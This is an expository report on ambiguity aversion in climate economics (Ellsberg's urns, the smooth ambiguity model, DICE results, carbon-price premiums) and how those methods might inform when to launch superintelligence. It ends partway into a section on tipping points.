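# Using ambiguity-averse climate economics to time a risky AI transition

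## Background: ambiguity, climate policy and the choice of a launch date

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, whereas risk means the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Many people prefer a gamble with known probabilities to an otherwise equal one whose probabilities are in doubt, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Climate economists have worked out what this preference implies for a planner deciding how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Their methods might also help a planner decide when to launch a technology that could end in catastrophe, while other dangers persist for as long as the planner waits. The usual example is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.

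### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first holds an unknown number of red balls, from 0 to 100, and the second holds exactly 50 of each color. A player who bets on a color and draws a ball of that color wins $100. Most players do not care which color they bet on within either urn, but they prefer to draw from the second urn whether they are betting on red or black.

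No set of probabilities can produce that pair of choices. Preferring the second urn for red implies that red is more probable there than in the first, and preferring it for black implies the same about black. In each urn the two probabilities sum to 1, so adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1. The choices therefore violate the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. Anyone who satisfies those axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes averaged with a single set of probabilities. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, mostly answers to hypothetical questions, but a number of people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms. Even players who had seen one red and one black ball drawn from the first urn still valued a draw from it well below a draw from the second.

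A candidate model is one complete probabilistic description of the world. The first urn has 101 candidate models, one for each possible number of red balls. Model weights are the probabilities that the player assigns to the candidates. With equal weights, the overall chance of red is exactly one half, the same as in the second urn, so a player who maximizes expected utility has no reason to favor either urn. An ambiguity-averse player prefers the second urn because it has a single candidate, under which a bet on red has expected winnings of $50, while the expected winnings for the first urn range from $0 to $100 across its candidates.

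Such a player acts as if weight had moved toward the candidates in which the bet does badly, a shift this report calls pessimistic reweighting. Suppose that, for a bet on red, it lowers the average number of red balls in the first urn to 40. The bet is then worth $40, and the player prefers the second urn. For a bet on black, the weight moves toward urns with few black balls, and the player again prefers the second urn. No fixed set of probabilities reproduces both choices, because which candidates count as pessimistic depends on the bet. Climate economists build this shift into their models in two main ways. The smooth ambiguity model averages a concave function of expected utility over the candidates. Robust control looks for the policy that does best against an imagined opponent who distorts the probabilities and is penalized for doing so.

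Ellsberg thought ambiguity could be high even where information is plentiful, if that information is unreliable or conflicting, and he expected the results of research and development to look ambiguous to most people. Economists disagree about whether a public planner should be averse to ambiguity. Many regard Ellsberg's result as one of the mistakes people make about probability, while other theorists hold that the aversion can be rational when information is poor. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, doubt that any argument will settle the question, and compare it to disagreements over values, on which reasonable people differ. A planner who rejects ambiguity aversion can use expected utility alone, so everything below about its effects assumes that the planner accepts it.

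### The climate decision

Burning fossil fuel brings benefits now and does harm later. The benefits are mostly known and have a market price, but the damage figures, as Jensen and Traeger point out in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, rest on a limited number of estimates and a good deal of guesswork. Abatement, which means cutting emissions below what they would otherwise be, reduces output today and avoids warming decades from now. The planner has to decide how much to abate, and when.

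Economists study that decision with integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The most widely used is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes its 2023 version. DICE is a growth model in which a planner divides output among consumption, investment and abatement to maximize the discounted sum of people's utility over time. Emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output by 3.1 percent at 3 °C and 7 percent at 4.5 °C. Eliminating emissions would have cost 11 percent of output in 2020, but the cost falls to 2.7 percent by 2100. With these inputs, the best policy reduces emissions gradually, with cuts of 39 percent by 2050 and 84 percent by 2100. Warming then reaches 2.6 °C at the end of the century, compared with 3.6 °C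 under current policies.

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A planner who balances costs against benefits will cut emissions until avoiding the next ton costs about that much. For emissions in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $66 if current policies continue and at $50 on the best path, where there is less warming for the extra ton to add to. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future consumption loses value in the calculation. It is $32 at a rate of 5 percent and $485 at 1 percent. Part of that spread reflects disagreement about how much future people should count, a dispute over values that would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

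Fixing the discount rate still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimated that cost at $185 per tonne with a 2 percent rate, when the US government was using $51. DICE gives $176 at the same rate, so the two models are closer than their headline figures suggest. But the 5th to 95th percentile range around the $185 estimate is $44 to $413. Rennert and colleagues treat this spread as risk by putting a probability distribution on each uncertain input. There is also ambiguity if we are unsure that those distributions are right.

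There is good reason to doubt the probabilities assigned to climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. DICE sets it at 3.0 °C, the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives 2.5 to 4 °C as the likely range (about two chances in three). A wrong value matters. In a version of DICE with a newer climate component, *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) attributes a fivefold spread in the social cost of carbon to uncertainty about the climate alone, on a path that overshoots 1.5 °C. Heal and Millner compare some twenty published probability distributions for climate sensitivity. Nearly all make a value under 1 °C very unlikely. They differ most at the high values, and therefore in how probable they make the worst outcomes.

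Each of those distributions can serve as a candidate model, but the weights placed on them are a matter of judgment. The underlying climate models share components and historical data, so twenty studies are not twenty independent measurements. Heal and Millner remark that finding out which model is best would require an exact copy of the Earth to expose to more carbon dioxide. The science remains unsettled. IntelliNews, in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reports on a team that used satellite measurements of the planet's energy balance to estimate the short-term response to a doubling of carbon dioxide, a smaller quantity than climate sensitivity. The team's best estimate is 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C.

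### The launch decision

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares choosing when to launch superintelligence to choosing when to operate on a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it a small daily risk of death accumulates. A more skillful surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die waiting. Bostrom argues that forgoing the technology is not a safe baseline, because a society that waits remains exposed to other threats to its survival, including some that the technology could have removed.

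In simplified form, the planner weighs two quantities. Launch risk is the chance that the launch itself ends in catastrophe. Background hazard is the yearly chance of disaster from other causes before the launch. Waiting lowers launch risk, at a pace set by the progress of safety work, but prolongs exposure to the background hazard. Suppose launch risk is 10 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, while the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The first year of waiting lowers launch risk by one percentage point and adds about a tenth of a point of background risk, so waiting is worthwhile. Once launch risk is down to 1 percent, another year lowers it by only a tenth of a point, about as much as the background risk it adds.

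Those figures are illustrative, and much depends on what counts as background hazard. Bostrom takes the standpoint of people now alive, so he includes ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day. A planner concerned with the survival of civilization would count only disasters that threaten it, so the yearly hazard would be far lower and waiting would add less risk. Bostrom also treats the launch as happening on a single date, though he grants that it may be a gradual series of advances and deployments.

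In the terms of the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, background hazard is a state risk, which comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates with the time spent there. An asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there has been another year in which it could. Launch risk is a step risk, which comes from moving from one condition to another. The EA Forum cites chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls step risk "transition risk". A state risk is always a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, whereas a step risk creates no general presumption for or against delay. The case for delaying a step has to rest on some particular fact, such as safety research that makes a later step less dangerous than an earlier one.

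### Why borrow from climate economics

Both problems involve a possible catastrophe and only one planet, so repeated trials are impossible. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that pinning down a one-percent chance might take a thousand trials, with about ten bad outcomes, and that no such record can exist for existential risks. People also disagree about the probabilities, probably more for an AI launch than for the climate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom, while Bostrom's calculations include initial risks low enough that launching immediately is the best choice. A planner could treat each view as a candidate model, with its own launch risk, background hazard and rate of safety progress, but would then have the same difficulty weighting the models as with climate sensitivity.

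Climate economists have already framed the question as one of timing. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) ask whether to act now or wait until we learn more, and how much weight to give best guesses against potentially bad outcomes. Both questions apply directly to an AI launch. They also distinguish ambiguity across models from misspecification, the possibility that every model considered is flawed in unknown ways. Misspecification seems at least as serious a worry as ambiguity for a technology without precedent.

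Climate economists' findings are harder to apply to AI than their methods. Even the starting point, that doubt about the probabilities calls for more abatement, is contested. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) showed that greater ambiguity aversion can raise or lower abatement depending on the details of the model, and that in some plausible cases it greatly increases the value of abating. Jensen and Traeger calculate that ambiguity aversion adds almost nothing to the carbon price when the planner can adjust policy along the way.

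In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) took 100 versions of the climate economy with no agreed probabilities and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for whichever version turns out to be true. This rule differs from the two introduced above and needs no model weights. The policy it selects eliminates net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years before the policy that maximizes expected welfare with equal weights on all the versions. It cuts emissions faster because emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much produces, on average, four times the regret of emitting that much too little, especially in versions where warming does lasting damage to economic growth. If the climate problem had the opposite asymmetry, the same rule could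 well have favored slower cuts.

It is not obvious whether ambiguity aversion favors launching sooner or later. A planner who fears the models with high launch risk has a reason to wait, while one who fears the models with high background hazard has a reason to launch sooner, much as Ellsberg's player fears a shortage of red balls or of black ones depending on the bet. So before borrowing any climate result, we have to ask whether it follows from ambiguity aversion itself, and would hold for any ambiguity-averse planner, or from the structure of the climate problem.

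## Testing which way ambiguity aversion moves abatement

A planner who doubts the probabilities still has to choose a level of abatement, and needs a rule that combines the candidate models, their weights and the planner's ambiguity aversion into a single value for each policy. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a rule that several climate economists have since adopted. This rule leads to a test of whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers abatement, and the same test works for other choices along a scale, such as how long to postpone a launch.

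### The smooth ambiguity model

Let a be the action, here the fraction of emissions that the planner cuts. For each candidate model m, EUₘ(a) is the expected utility of choosing a if that model is correct. The planner gives model m the weight qₘ, and the weights sum to 1. A planner who maximizes expected utility picks the action with the highest weighted average of EUₘ(a). In the smooth ambiguity model, the planner first applies a function φ to each expected utility and then takes the average:

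V(a) = Σ qₘ φ(EUₘ(a))

The planner chooses a to maximize V. The function φ is increasing because the planner always prefers more expected utility. For an ambiguity-averse planner, φ is also concave, meaning it flattens out as expected utility rises, so losing a unit of expected utility in a bad model matters more to the planner than gaining one in a good model. If φ is a straight line, V ranks policies the same way expected utility does, and the planner is ambiguity-neutral.

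To apply the formula to Ellsberg's urns, suppose that utility equals money and φ is the square root. Across the unknown urn's 101 equally weighted models, the square root of expected winnings averages 6.65, which is the square root of about $44. The player therefore values a bet on red or black from that urn at about $44, and in both cases prefers the known urn, where the bet is worth $50.

Klibanoff and colleagues regard the separation of ambiguity from the attitude to it as a key feature of their model. The candidate models and their weights describe what the planner believes, and the curvature of φ describes how much the planner dislikes not knowing which model is right. An economist can therefore keep the beliefs fixed and vary only the aversion, as a test of its effect requires. The formula rests on axioms about two sorts of bet. Millner, Dietz and Heal explain in *Scientific Ambiguity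 and Climate Policy* (2012) that a person who satisfies the axioms uses expected utility both for bets with known probabilities and for bets on which model is correct. Ambiguity aversion amounts to being more cautious about bets on the models than about bets with known probabilities.

The planner needs a weight for each model, and for climate sensitivity Millner and colleagues gave equal weights to twenty published distributions. In a draft of the same work, they said they were somewhat uneasy about relying on such weights. Someone who cannot say how probable each model is might assign probabilities to different sets of weights, but would then have to justify those probabilities too, and so on without end.

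### Pessimistic reweighting

At the best level of abatement, a small change in either direction leaves V unchanged. Let Bₘ(a) be the marginal benefit of abatement in model m, meaning the change in expected utility from abating slightly more, after subtracting the cost. It is positive if the planner should abate more under that model and negative if the planner should abate less. The condition for the best action is

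Σ qₘ φ′(EUₘ(a)) Bₘ(a) = 0

where φ′ is the slope of φ. For an ambiguity-neutral planner the slope is the same everywhere, so the condition is just that the weighted average of the marginal benefits equals zero. For an ambiguity-averse planner the slope is steeper where expected utility is lower. Dividing by the sum of all the terms qₙφ′(EUₙ(a)) turns the multipliers into a new set of weights that sum to 1:

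wₘ = qₘ φ′(EUₘ(a)) / Σ qₙ φ′(EUₙ(a))

At the optimum, the planner behaves exactly like someone who maximizes expected utility with the adjusted weights wₘ in place of qₘ. A more ambiguity-averse planner puts more weight on the models with low expected utility, so the reweighting is more pessimistic.

The planner has to solve for the adjusted weights and the action together, because the weights depend on the action. If abatement mostly helps in the bad model, more abatement brings that model's welfare closer to the others and reduces its extra weight.

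The exponential form φ(x) = −exp(−γx) is convenient for calculation. Here γ measures aversion, and each adjusted weight is proportional to qₘ exp(−γEUₘ). If one model's expected utility is one unit lower than another's, its weight relative to the other is multiplied by exp(γ). As γ grows without limit, all the weight goes to the model with the lowest expected utility, or is split among models that tie for lowest. Jensen and Traeger identify this limit with maximin expected utility, which judges each policy only by its expected utility under the least favorable model.

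Even with unlimited ambiguity aversion, the planner does not assume that the worst conceivable outcome will happen, because the worst model still contains a range of outcomes with known probabilities. But the models' original weights no longer matter, so a model with a weight of one in a million counts as much as one with a weight of one half. The choice of policy therefore depends on which models the planner includes.

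### The direction test

To find the direction of the effect, start from the action a₀ that an ambiguity-neutral planner would choose. There the weighted average of the marginal benefits is zero. Now make the planner averse by giving φ some curvature, and see whether V is rising or falling at a₀. Its slope is the sum of qₘφ′(EUₘ)Bₘ. Because the Bₘ average to zero, that sum is the covariance of φ′(EUₘ) and Bₘ across the models:

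V′(a₀) = Cov(φ′(EUₘ(a₀)), Bₘ(a₀))

Aversion raises the action if the covariance is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Roughly speaking, because φ′ is higher in models with lower expected utility, aversion raises abatement when the marginal benefit of abatement is higher in those models.

The test depends on some regularity conditions:

- Expected utility is a concave function of the action in every model, so additional abatement brings diminishing returns. Together with a concave φ, this ensures that V has a single peak. If V is rising at a₀, the peak must lie at a higher a.
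- The action varies continuously, the functions are smooth, and a₀ lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible actions. A neutral planner who already abates as much as possible cannot respond to aversion by abating more.
- The list of models and the weights qₘ do not depend on the action.
- The planner chooses once and does not revise the choice after learning more.

If concavity fails, the covariance still gives the direction of a small improvement from a₀, but the best action could be somewhere else entirely.

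The covariance is zero if expected utility is the same in every model, however much the marginal benefits differ, because no model then receives extra weight. It is also zero if the marginal benefit is the same in every model, even if expected utility varies widely. In that case, reweighting the models makes the planner more pessimistic but gives no reason to act differently. A large amount of ambiguity therefore need not have a large effect on policy.

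The test is simpler when aversion is slight. Over a small range, φ′ is close to a straight line with a negative slope, so the covariance has the opposite sign to Cov(EUₘ, Bₘ). Cov(EUₘ, Bₘ) is half the rate at which the variance of expected utility across models changes as abatement increases. A slightly averse planner therefore abates less if abatement widens the spread of expected utility across models, and more if it narrows the spread, because it then works like insurance against having the wrong model.

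### A two-model example

Suppose two equally weighted models differ only in how much damage warming does. Measured in units of utility, damage without any abatement is 2 in the mild model and 10 in the severe one, and it falls in proportion to the emissions cut. Cutting a fraction a of emissions costs 6a² in both models. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Expected utility is then

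mild: −2(1 − a) − 6a²

severe: −10(1 − a) − 6a²

and the marginal benefits are 2 − 12a and 10 − 12a. Their average is 6 − 12a, so the neutral planner cuts emissions by half. At that point expected utility is −2.5 in the mild model and −6.5 in the severe one, while the marginal benefits are −4 and +4. The model with the lower expected utility has the higher marginal benefit, so aversion must raise abatement.

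At 50 percent abatement, the gap in expected utility between the two models is 4. If φ is exponential with γ = 0.25, the severe model therefore gets exp(0.25 × 4) ≈ 2.7 times the mild model's weight, or 73 percent of the total. The planner responds by abating more, which narrows the gap and reduces the extra weight. This adjustment settles at 62 percent abatement, with a weight of 68 percent on the severe model.

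Now suppose the damage is known and the cost is ambiguous. Damage is 6(1 − a) in both models, while abatement costs 2a² in the cheap model and 10a² in the expensive one. The neutral planner again cuts emissions by half. At that level, expected utility is −3.5 in the cheap model and −5.5 in the expensive one, and the marginal benefit of abatement is +4 in the cheap model and −4 in the expensive one. Aversion therefore lowers abatement, because the planner's worst case is now the model in which further abatement reduces expected utility.

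| Aversion (γ) | Abatement when damage is ambiguous | Weight on the severe model | Abatement when cost is ambiguous | Weight on the expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 68% | 44% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 88% | 37% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 83% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The same preferences now change policy in the opposite direction because the ambiguity has moved from the benefits of abatement to its costs. At γ = 0.25, cost ambiguity has about half as large an effect as benefit ambiguity. At 50 percent abatement, the expensive model is only 2 units worse than the cheap one, whereas the severe model is 4 units worse than the mild one, so ambiguity aversion shifts less weight to the worse model.

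If both damage and cost are ambiguous, the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on how the two are correlated. If severe damage always comes with expensive abatement, and mild damage with cheap abatement, expected utility at 50 percent abatement is −7.5 in one model and −1.5 in the other, a wider gap than in either earlier case. Yet the best level of abatement is 50 percent in both models, so no amount of ambiguity aversion changes the policy.

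### More than two models

With two models, ambiguity aversion raises abatement if the model with lower expected utility has the higher marginal benefit of abatement, and lowers it if that model has the lower marginal benefit. With more models, ranking them by expected utility and by marginal benefit may produce orders that neither match nor reverse each other. Millner and colleagues proved a theorem for a single choice of abatement that covers any number of models, provided expected utility is concave in abatement in each one. If models with lower expected utility have higher marginal benefits at every level of abatement, any increase in ambiguity aversion raises the best level of abatement. If they have lower marginal benefits at every level, any increase in aversion lowers it.

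At the less averse planner's optimum, the weighted marginal benefits sum to zero, so the positive terms offset the negative ones. Making φ more concave multiplies every term by a positive factor, which is larger for models with lower expected utility. When the rankings are opposed, the positive terms belong to the models with the lowest expected utility and receive the larger factors, so the sum becomes positive and the more averse planner wants more abatement. The rankings matter only at the starting optimum, so a planner comparing neutrality with some degree of aversion can check the models at a₀ alone.

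The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the rankings hold at every level of abatement, the curves of expected utility never cross, and Millner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong restriction. If the models are not in order, the covariance still gives the right answer, but the answer may depend on how averse the planner is. Consider three equally weighted models with these values at the neutral optimum:

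| Model | Expected utility | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +3 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 |

The marginal benefits sum to zero, as they should. More abatement narrows the spread of expected utility here, mainly because it helps in model 2, so a slightly averse planner abates more. A very averse planner puts almost all the weight on model 1, where more abatement does harm, and so abates less. With the exponential φ, the effect of aversion on abatement reverses when γ reaches about 1. For strong aversion, calculating the full covariance is safer than checking whether abatement narrows the spread.

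Millner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two models. In one, emissions do not affect the climate. In the other they do, and abatement makes a low-damage outcome more likely than a high-damage one. Expected utility is lower in the second model and abatement is more useful there, so ambiguity aversion raises abatement. But they assume that abatement costs the same in both models, and without ambiguity about costs, aversion could hardly have lowered abatement in this example.

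The working paper by Millner and colleagues includes another example, which the published article omits. The average damage from warming is uncertain, each unit of abatement removes a fixed share of the damage, and each unit has the same cost. They conclude that aversion raises abatement if its expected benefit exceeds its cost and lowers it otherwise. There is a sign error in their solution. Maximizing their objective gives

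a = 1/b₁ − (b₁μ + b₂) / (A b₁² S), where S = σ² + (1 + ξ)σ₀²

Here b₁ is the share of damage that a unit of abatement removes, b₂ is its cost, and μ is the expected effect of warming on consumption, which is negative. A is risk aversion, ξ is ambiguity aversion, σ² is the variance of damage within each model, and σ₀² is the variance of average damage across models.

When a equals 1/b₁, abatement removes all the damage and therefore all the ambiguity. Greater aversion increases S, which shrinks the second term and moves the planner's choice toward 1/b₁ from either side. If abatement costs more than its expected benefit, the neutral planner stops short of removing all the damage, and aversion raises abatement. With A and b₁ equal to 1, μ equal to −1, b₂ equal to 2 and both variances equal to 1, raising ξ from 0 to 1 increases abatement from 50 to 67 percent. Aversion lowers abatement only if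 the planner starts out abating more than is needed to remove all the damage, which makes little sense for the climate. So this example does not support the claim that aversion can reduce abatement. Better support comes from the half of the theorem in which the rankings agree, and from ambiguity about costs.

### Costs now, benefits later

So far, the planner has applied φ to an expected utility that includes both costs and benefits. In climate policy, the costs are more or less known and come decades before the benefits, and this delay introduces another effect. Lange and Treich studied a stylized two-period problem in 2008. According to Jensen and Traeger, they concluded that even in a linear model of that kind, the effect of ambiguity on the best policy can have either sign.

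One reason appears in the analysis by Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*. In their model, abatement today reduces current consumption and lowers the probability of a climate catastrophe in the future. The planner adds today's utility to a discounted value for the future. That value is the sure level of utility that the planner would accept in exchange for the ambiguous one, found by averaging φ(EUₘ) and then inverting φ. If bₘ(a) is the marginal benefit of abatement in the future and β is the discount factor, the best policy satisfies

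marginal cost today = β K Σ wₘ bₘ(a)

The weights wₘ are the same pessimistic weights as before, applied now to future expected utility. The new factor K is the average of φ′(EUₘ) divided by φ′ at the sure equivalent. It measures how much more, or less, the planner values any improvement in the future because the future is ambiguous. In the one-period problem, K multiplies both costs and benefits, so it cancels.

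K exceeds 1 if the planner's absolute aversion to ambiguity falls as welfare rises, which economists call ambiguity prudence. Suppose φ is the logarithm, and two equally weighted models give future expected utilities of 1 and 4. The sure equivalent is 2, and K is 1.25. If a future benefit is the same in both models, reweighting them has no effect, but the planner still values the benefit 25 percent more than an ambiguity-neutral planner would. With constant absolute aversion, as in the exponential form, K is exactly 1. With increasing absolute aversion, K is below 1, and ambiguity makes the planner less willing to invest in the future.

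A planner may not be prudent in this sense. Berger and colleagues show that with one common choice of functions, in which relative aversion to risk and relative aversion to model uncertainty are both constant, prudence depends on risk aversion. The planner is prudent if relative risk aversion is below 1, and the effect disappears at exactly 1. Millner and colleagues report that many commentators consider values above 1 appropriate for climate policy. At those values, K falls below 1, which works against abatement. Pessimistic reweighting may still favor abatement, so the overall direction depends on which effect is larger.

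In some problems, prudence is enough to determine the direction of the effect. Berger (2015), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, found that ambiguity aversion leads a prudent person to put more effort into prevention, as long as the effort does not increase the ambiguity. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni state a similar result for abatement, measuring ambiguity by the variance across models of the probability of catastrophe. A planner with constant absolute aversion abates more if abatement lowers this variance, and a prudent planner does so even if the variance stays the same. They put no limit on how averse the planner may be, but the three-model example above suggests that one is needed, because a planner who cares almost only about the worst model may abate less even when abatement lowers the variance.

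### Which ambiguities matter most for the climate

In theory, ambiguity aversion can raise or lower abatement, depending on the facts about climate change. Millner and colleagues consider three sources of ambiguity: how strongly the climate responds to emissions, how much economic damage warming does, and what abatement costs. A planner who abates little is exposed mainly to the first two, and one who abates a lot mainly to the third. Millner and colleagues expect the ambiguity about climate and damage to dominate. At the high end of the estimates they cite, stabilizing carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million would cost about 10 percent of world output in present-value terms. They consider that small compared with the lasting global catastrophe they would expect if climate sensitivity exceeded 6 °C.

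That seems a good argument for starting to abate, but it weakens as the policy becomes more ambitious. In the two-model example, suppose damage and cost are both ambiguous, independent of each other, and each range from 2 to 10. At 50 percent abatement, damage contributes twice as much to the direction test as cost does, so slight aversion raises abatement. But if damage had the same spread and a high enough average for the neutral planner to cut emissions by more than about 59 percent, cost would contribute more and slight aversion would lower abatement. The threshold depends on the invented numbers and on the assumption that costs rise with the square of abatement. Still, the example shows that the same planner's aversion can favor more abatement when the starting policy is modest and less when it is already strict.

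There is some evidence on whether experts' views of the danger converge as emissions fall. Berger and colleagues used interviews that Zickfeld and colleagues had conducted with twelve climate scientists about a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northward. One scientist did not answer the question, and three saw no chance of a collapse at any level of warming considered. The other eight gave probabilities that rose with the temperature in 2100, measured relative to 2000:

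- At 2 °C of warming, four experts put the chance of collapse at 5 percent or more.
- At 4 °C, three put it at 40 percent or more.
- At 6 °C, two put it at 90 percent.

Abatement therefore reduces both the disagreement and the danger, so pessimistic reweighting favors more abatement. When fitting curves to the answers, Berger and colleagues assumed that every expert would give a probability of zero if there were no warming. That assumption produces some of the convergence at low temperatures, but the wide spread at high temperatures comes from the interviews. Their analytical model also treats the cost of abatement as known, which leaves out ambiguity about that cost, the kind most likely to reverse the result.

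Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang included that ambiguity in a 2025 smooth ambiguity model and varied each of the three sources. The publisher's summary, KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), reports an illustrative calculation. Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions to 51.49 percent below business as usual. Abatement then costs 0.80 percent of output, and climate damage takes another 1.46 percent.

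| Ambiguous quantity, with an averse planner | Best abatement | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.49% | – |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% | +5.44 |
| Economic damage | 54.11% | +2.62 |
| Abatement cost | 48.79% | −2.70 |

The figures for climate sensitivity and abatement cost both use an ambiguity parameter θ of 10, and their signs agree with the direction test. The sizes are specific to this calculation, in which cost ambiguity has about as large an effect as damage ambiguity. KeAi also reports that when sources of ambiguity are combined, climate sensitivity and damage reinforce each other, while damage and cost have opposing effects.

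Liu, Wang and Zhang also find that abatement can fall sharply, even to zero, if the planner believes scientists have overstated climate change or its damage. This result depends on the planner's beliefs rather than on ambiguity aversion, since a planner who maximizes expected utility could reach it by giving more weight to the mild models. Two equally ambiguity-averse planners can therefore want very different policies, either because they weight the models differently or because one doubts the damage estimates and the other doubts the cost estimates.

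## Measuring how much ambiguity aversion changes the carbon price

The direction test shows whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers abatement, but not by how much. A planner who passes the test might want a carbon price 1 percent higher, or twice as high. Economists who have calculated the ambiguity premium for the climate mostly find it is positive, but their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. These estimates depend heavily on what each model allows the planner to do after today's decision.

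### Why later choices affect the premium

Pessimistic reweighting is strong when expected utility differs a lot between the candidate models, and later policy can narrow that difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner cuts a fraction a of emissions today at a cost of 6a², and may cut a further fraction b later at a cost of 2b². Damage is D(1 − a − b)², where D is 2 in a mild model and 10 in a severe one. The models have equal weights, φ is exponential with γ = 1, and the carbon price is the marginal cost of today's cut.

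| What the planner can do later | Cut today, neutral planner | Cut today, averse planner | Ambiguity premium on the carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 58% | 17% |
| Make a second cut, with its size fixed today | 20.0% | 20.3% | 2% |
| Make a second cut after learning which model is right | 18.2% | 19.0% | 4% |

Without a second cut, the severe model is 2 units worse than the mild one at the neutral optimum, and its weight rises from 50 to 88 percent. A second cut reduces the gap to less than half a unit, so the severe model's weight rises only to about 60 percent.

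The premium is small in this example because the planner can cut emissions again, not because of learning. It is even slightly smaller for a planner who must fix the second cut today, because that planner commits to a large one as insurance against the severe model. A launch that nobody can undo is therefore more like the first row.

### Emission paths fixed in advance

In their DICE exercise, Millner and colleagues compared three fixed emission paths from earlier work with the model, rather than letting the planner choose a policy. One path was business as usual, one was meant to hold carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million (twice the pre-industrial level), and the strictest was meant to hold it at 420. The researchers ran each path through DICE for a range of climate sensitivities and evaluated the results with the smooth ambiguity model, weighting the twenty published distributions equally.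 They compared the paths by converting welfare into the constant level of consumption per person that would be just as good.

Millner and colleagues fixed the paths mainly for computational reasons. A planner who learns would have to update two parameters for each of the twenty distributions, plus nineteen independent weights, which adds 59 variables to the problem. As they explain in the published article, they instead used two extreme assumptions about learning, one in which the ambiguity disappears after a single period (thirty years in the working paper) and one in which it never changes.

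With DICE's standard damages, relative risk aversion of 2 and ambiguity that never changes, abatement produces these gains over business as usual:

| Path | Gain without ambiguity aversion | Gain with relative ambiguity aversion of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 560 parts per million | 0.63% | 0.76% |
| 420 parts per million | 0.09% | 0.25% |

The premium is 0.13 percentage points on the first path, about a fifth of the gain without ambiguity aversion. On the second path it is 0.16 points, nearly twice the gain without ambiguity aversion, because abatement there has little net benefit to begin with. These figures assume an aversion of 50, which is extreme. Millner and colleagues treat 10 as their representative value, at the top of a range of 5 to 10 that other economists had derived from experiments. The gain rises almost linearly with aversion, so an aversion of 10 adds only about 0.03 points.

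The gain from the 560 path is much larger if damages rise more steeply with warming. The standard damage function puts the loss from 5 °C of warming at 6.5 percent of output, although 5 °C is more than the difference between today's temperature and that of the last ice age. Following the economist Martin Weitzman, Millner and colleagues tried a function that gives the same 1.7 percent loss at 2.5 °C but 9 percent at 4 °C and 25 percent at 5 °C. The gain, which was below 4 percent at every level of risk aversion they tried with the standard function, rises to between 20 and 180 percent. An ambiguity aversion of 10 increases it substantially, especially when risk aversion is well above 1.

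They explain the pattern with a formula for the discount rate on future consumption:

ρ = δ + ημ − ½η²(σ² + σ₀²) − ½κ|1 − η²|σ₀²

Here δ is the discount rate on utility, η is relative risk aversion, μ is the average growth rate of consumption, σ² is the variance of growth within each model, σ₀² is the variance of average growth across models, and κ is relative ambiguity aversion. Only the last term involves κ. It lowers the discount rate, which makes distant benefits worth more. The term is zero when η is 1, and ambiguity aversion also has no effect at that value in the DICE runs. It is tiny when the models predict similar growth, as they do under standard damages. Steep damages make the spread in growth 10 to 100 times larger in the twenty-second century. The formula assumes a simpler kind of uncertainty than DICE does, so it explains the pattern of the DICE results better than their exact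 sizes.

Under standard damages, the two assumptions about learning give almost identical results when ambiguity aversion is 10. This is as expected, because information cannot improve a fixed policy. These results are gains from whole policies, whereas a carbon price measures the harm from one more ton, so a large premium on the policy gain does not imply an equally large premium on the carbon price.

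### Tipping points

A climate catastrophe can be represented as steep damages or as a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the climate system changes irreversibly. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, study a planner who does not know where the threshold is and can adjust policy every year. The details below come from the earlier working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012).

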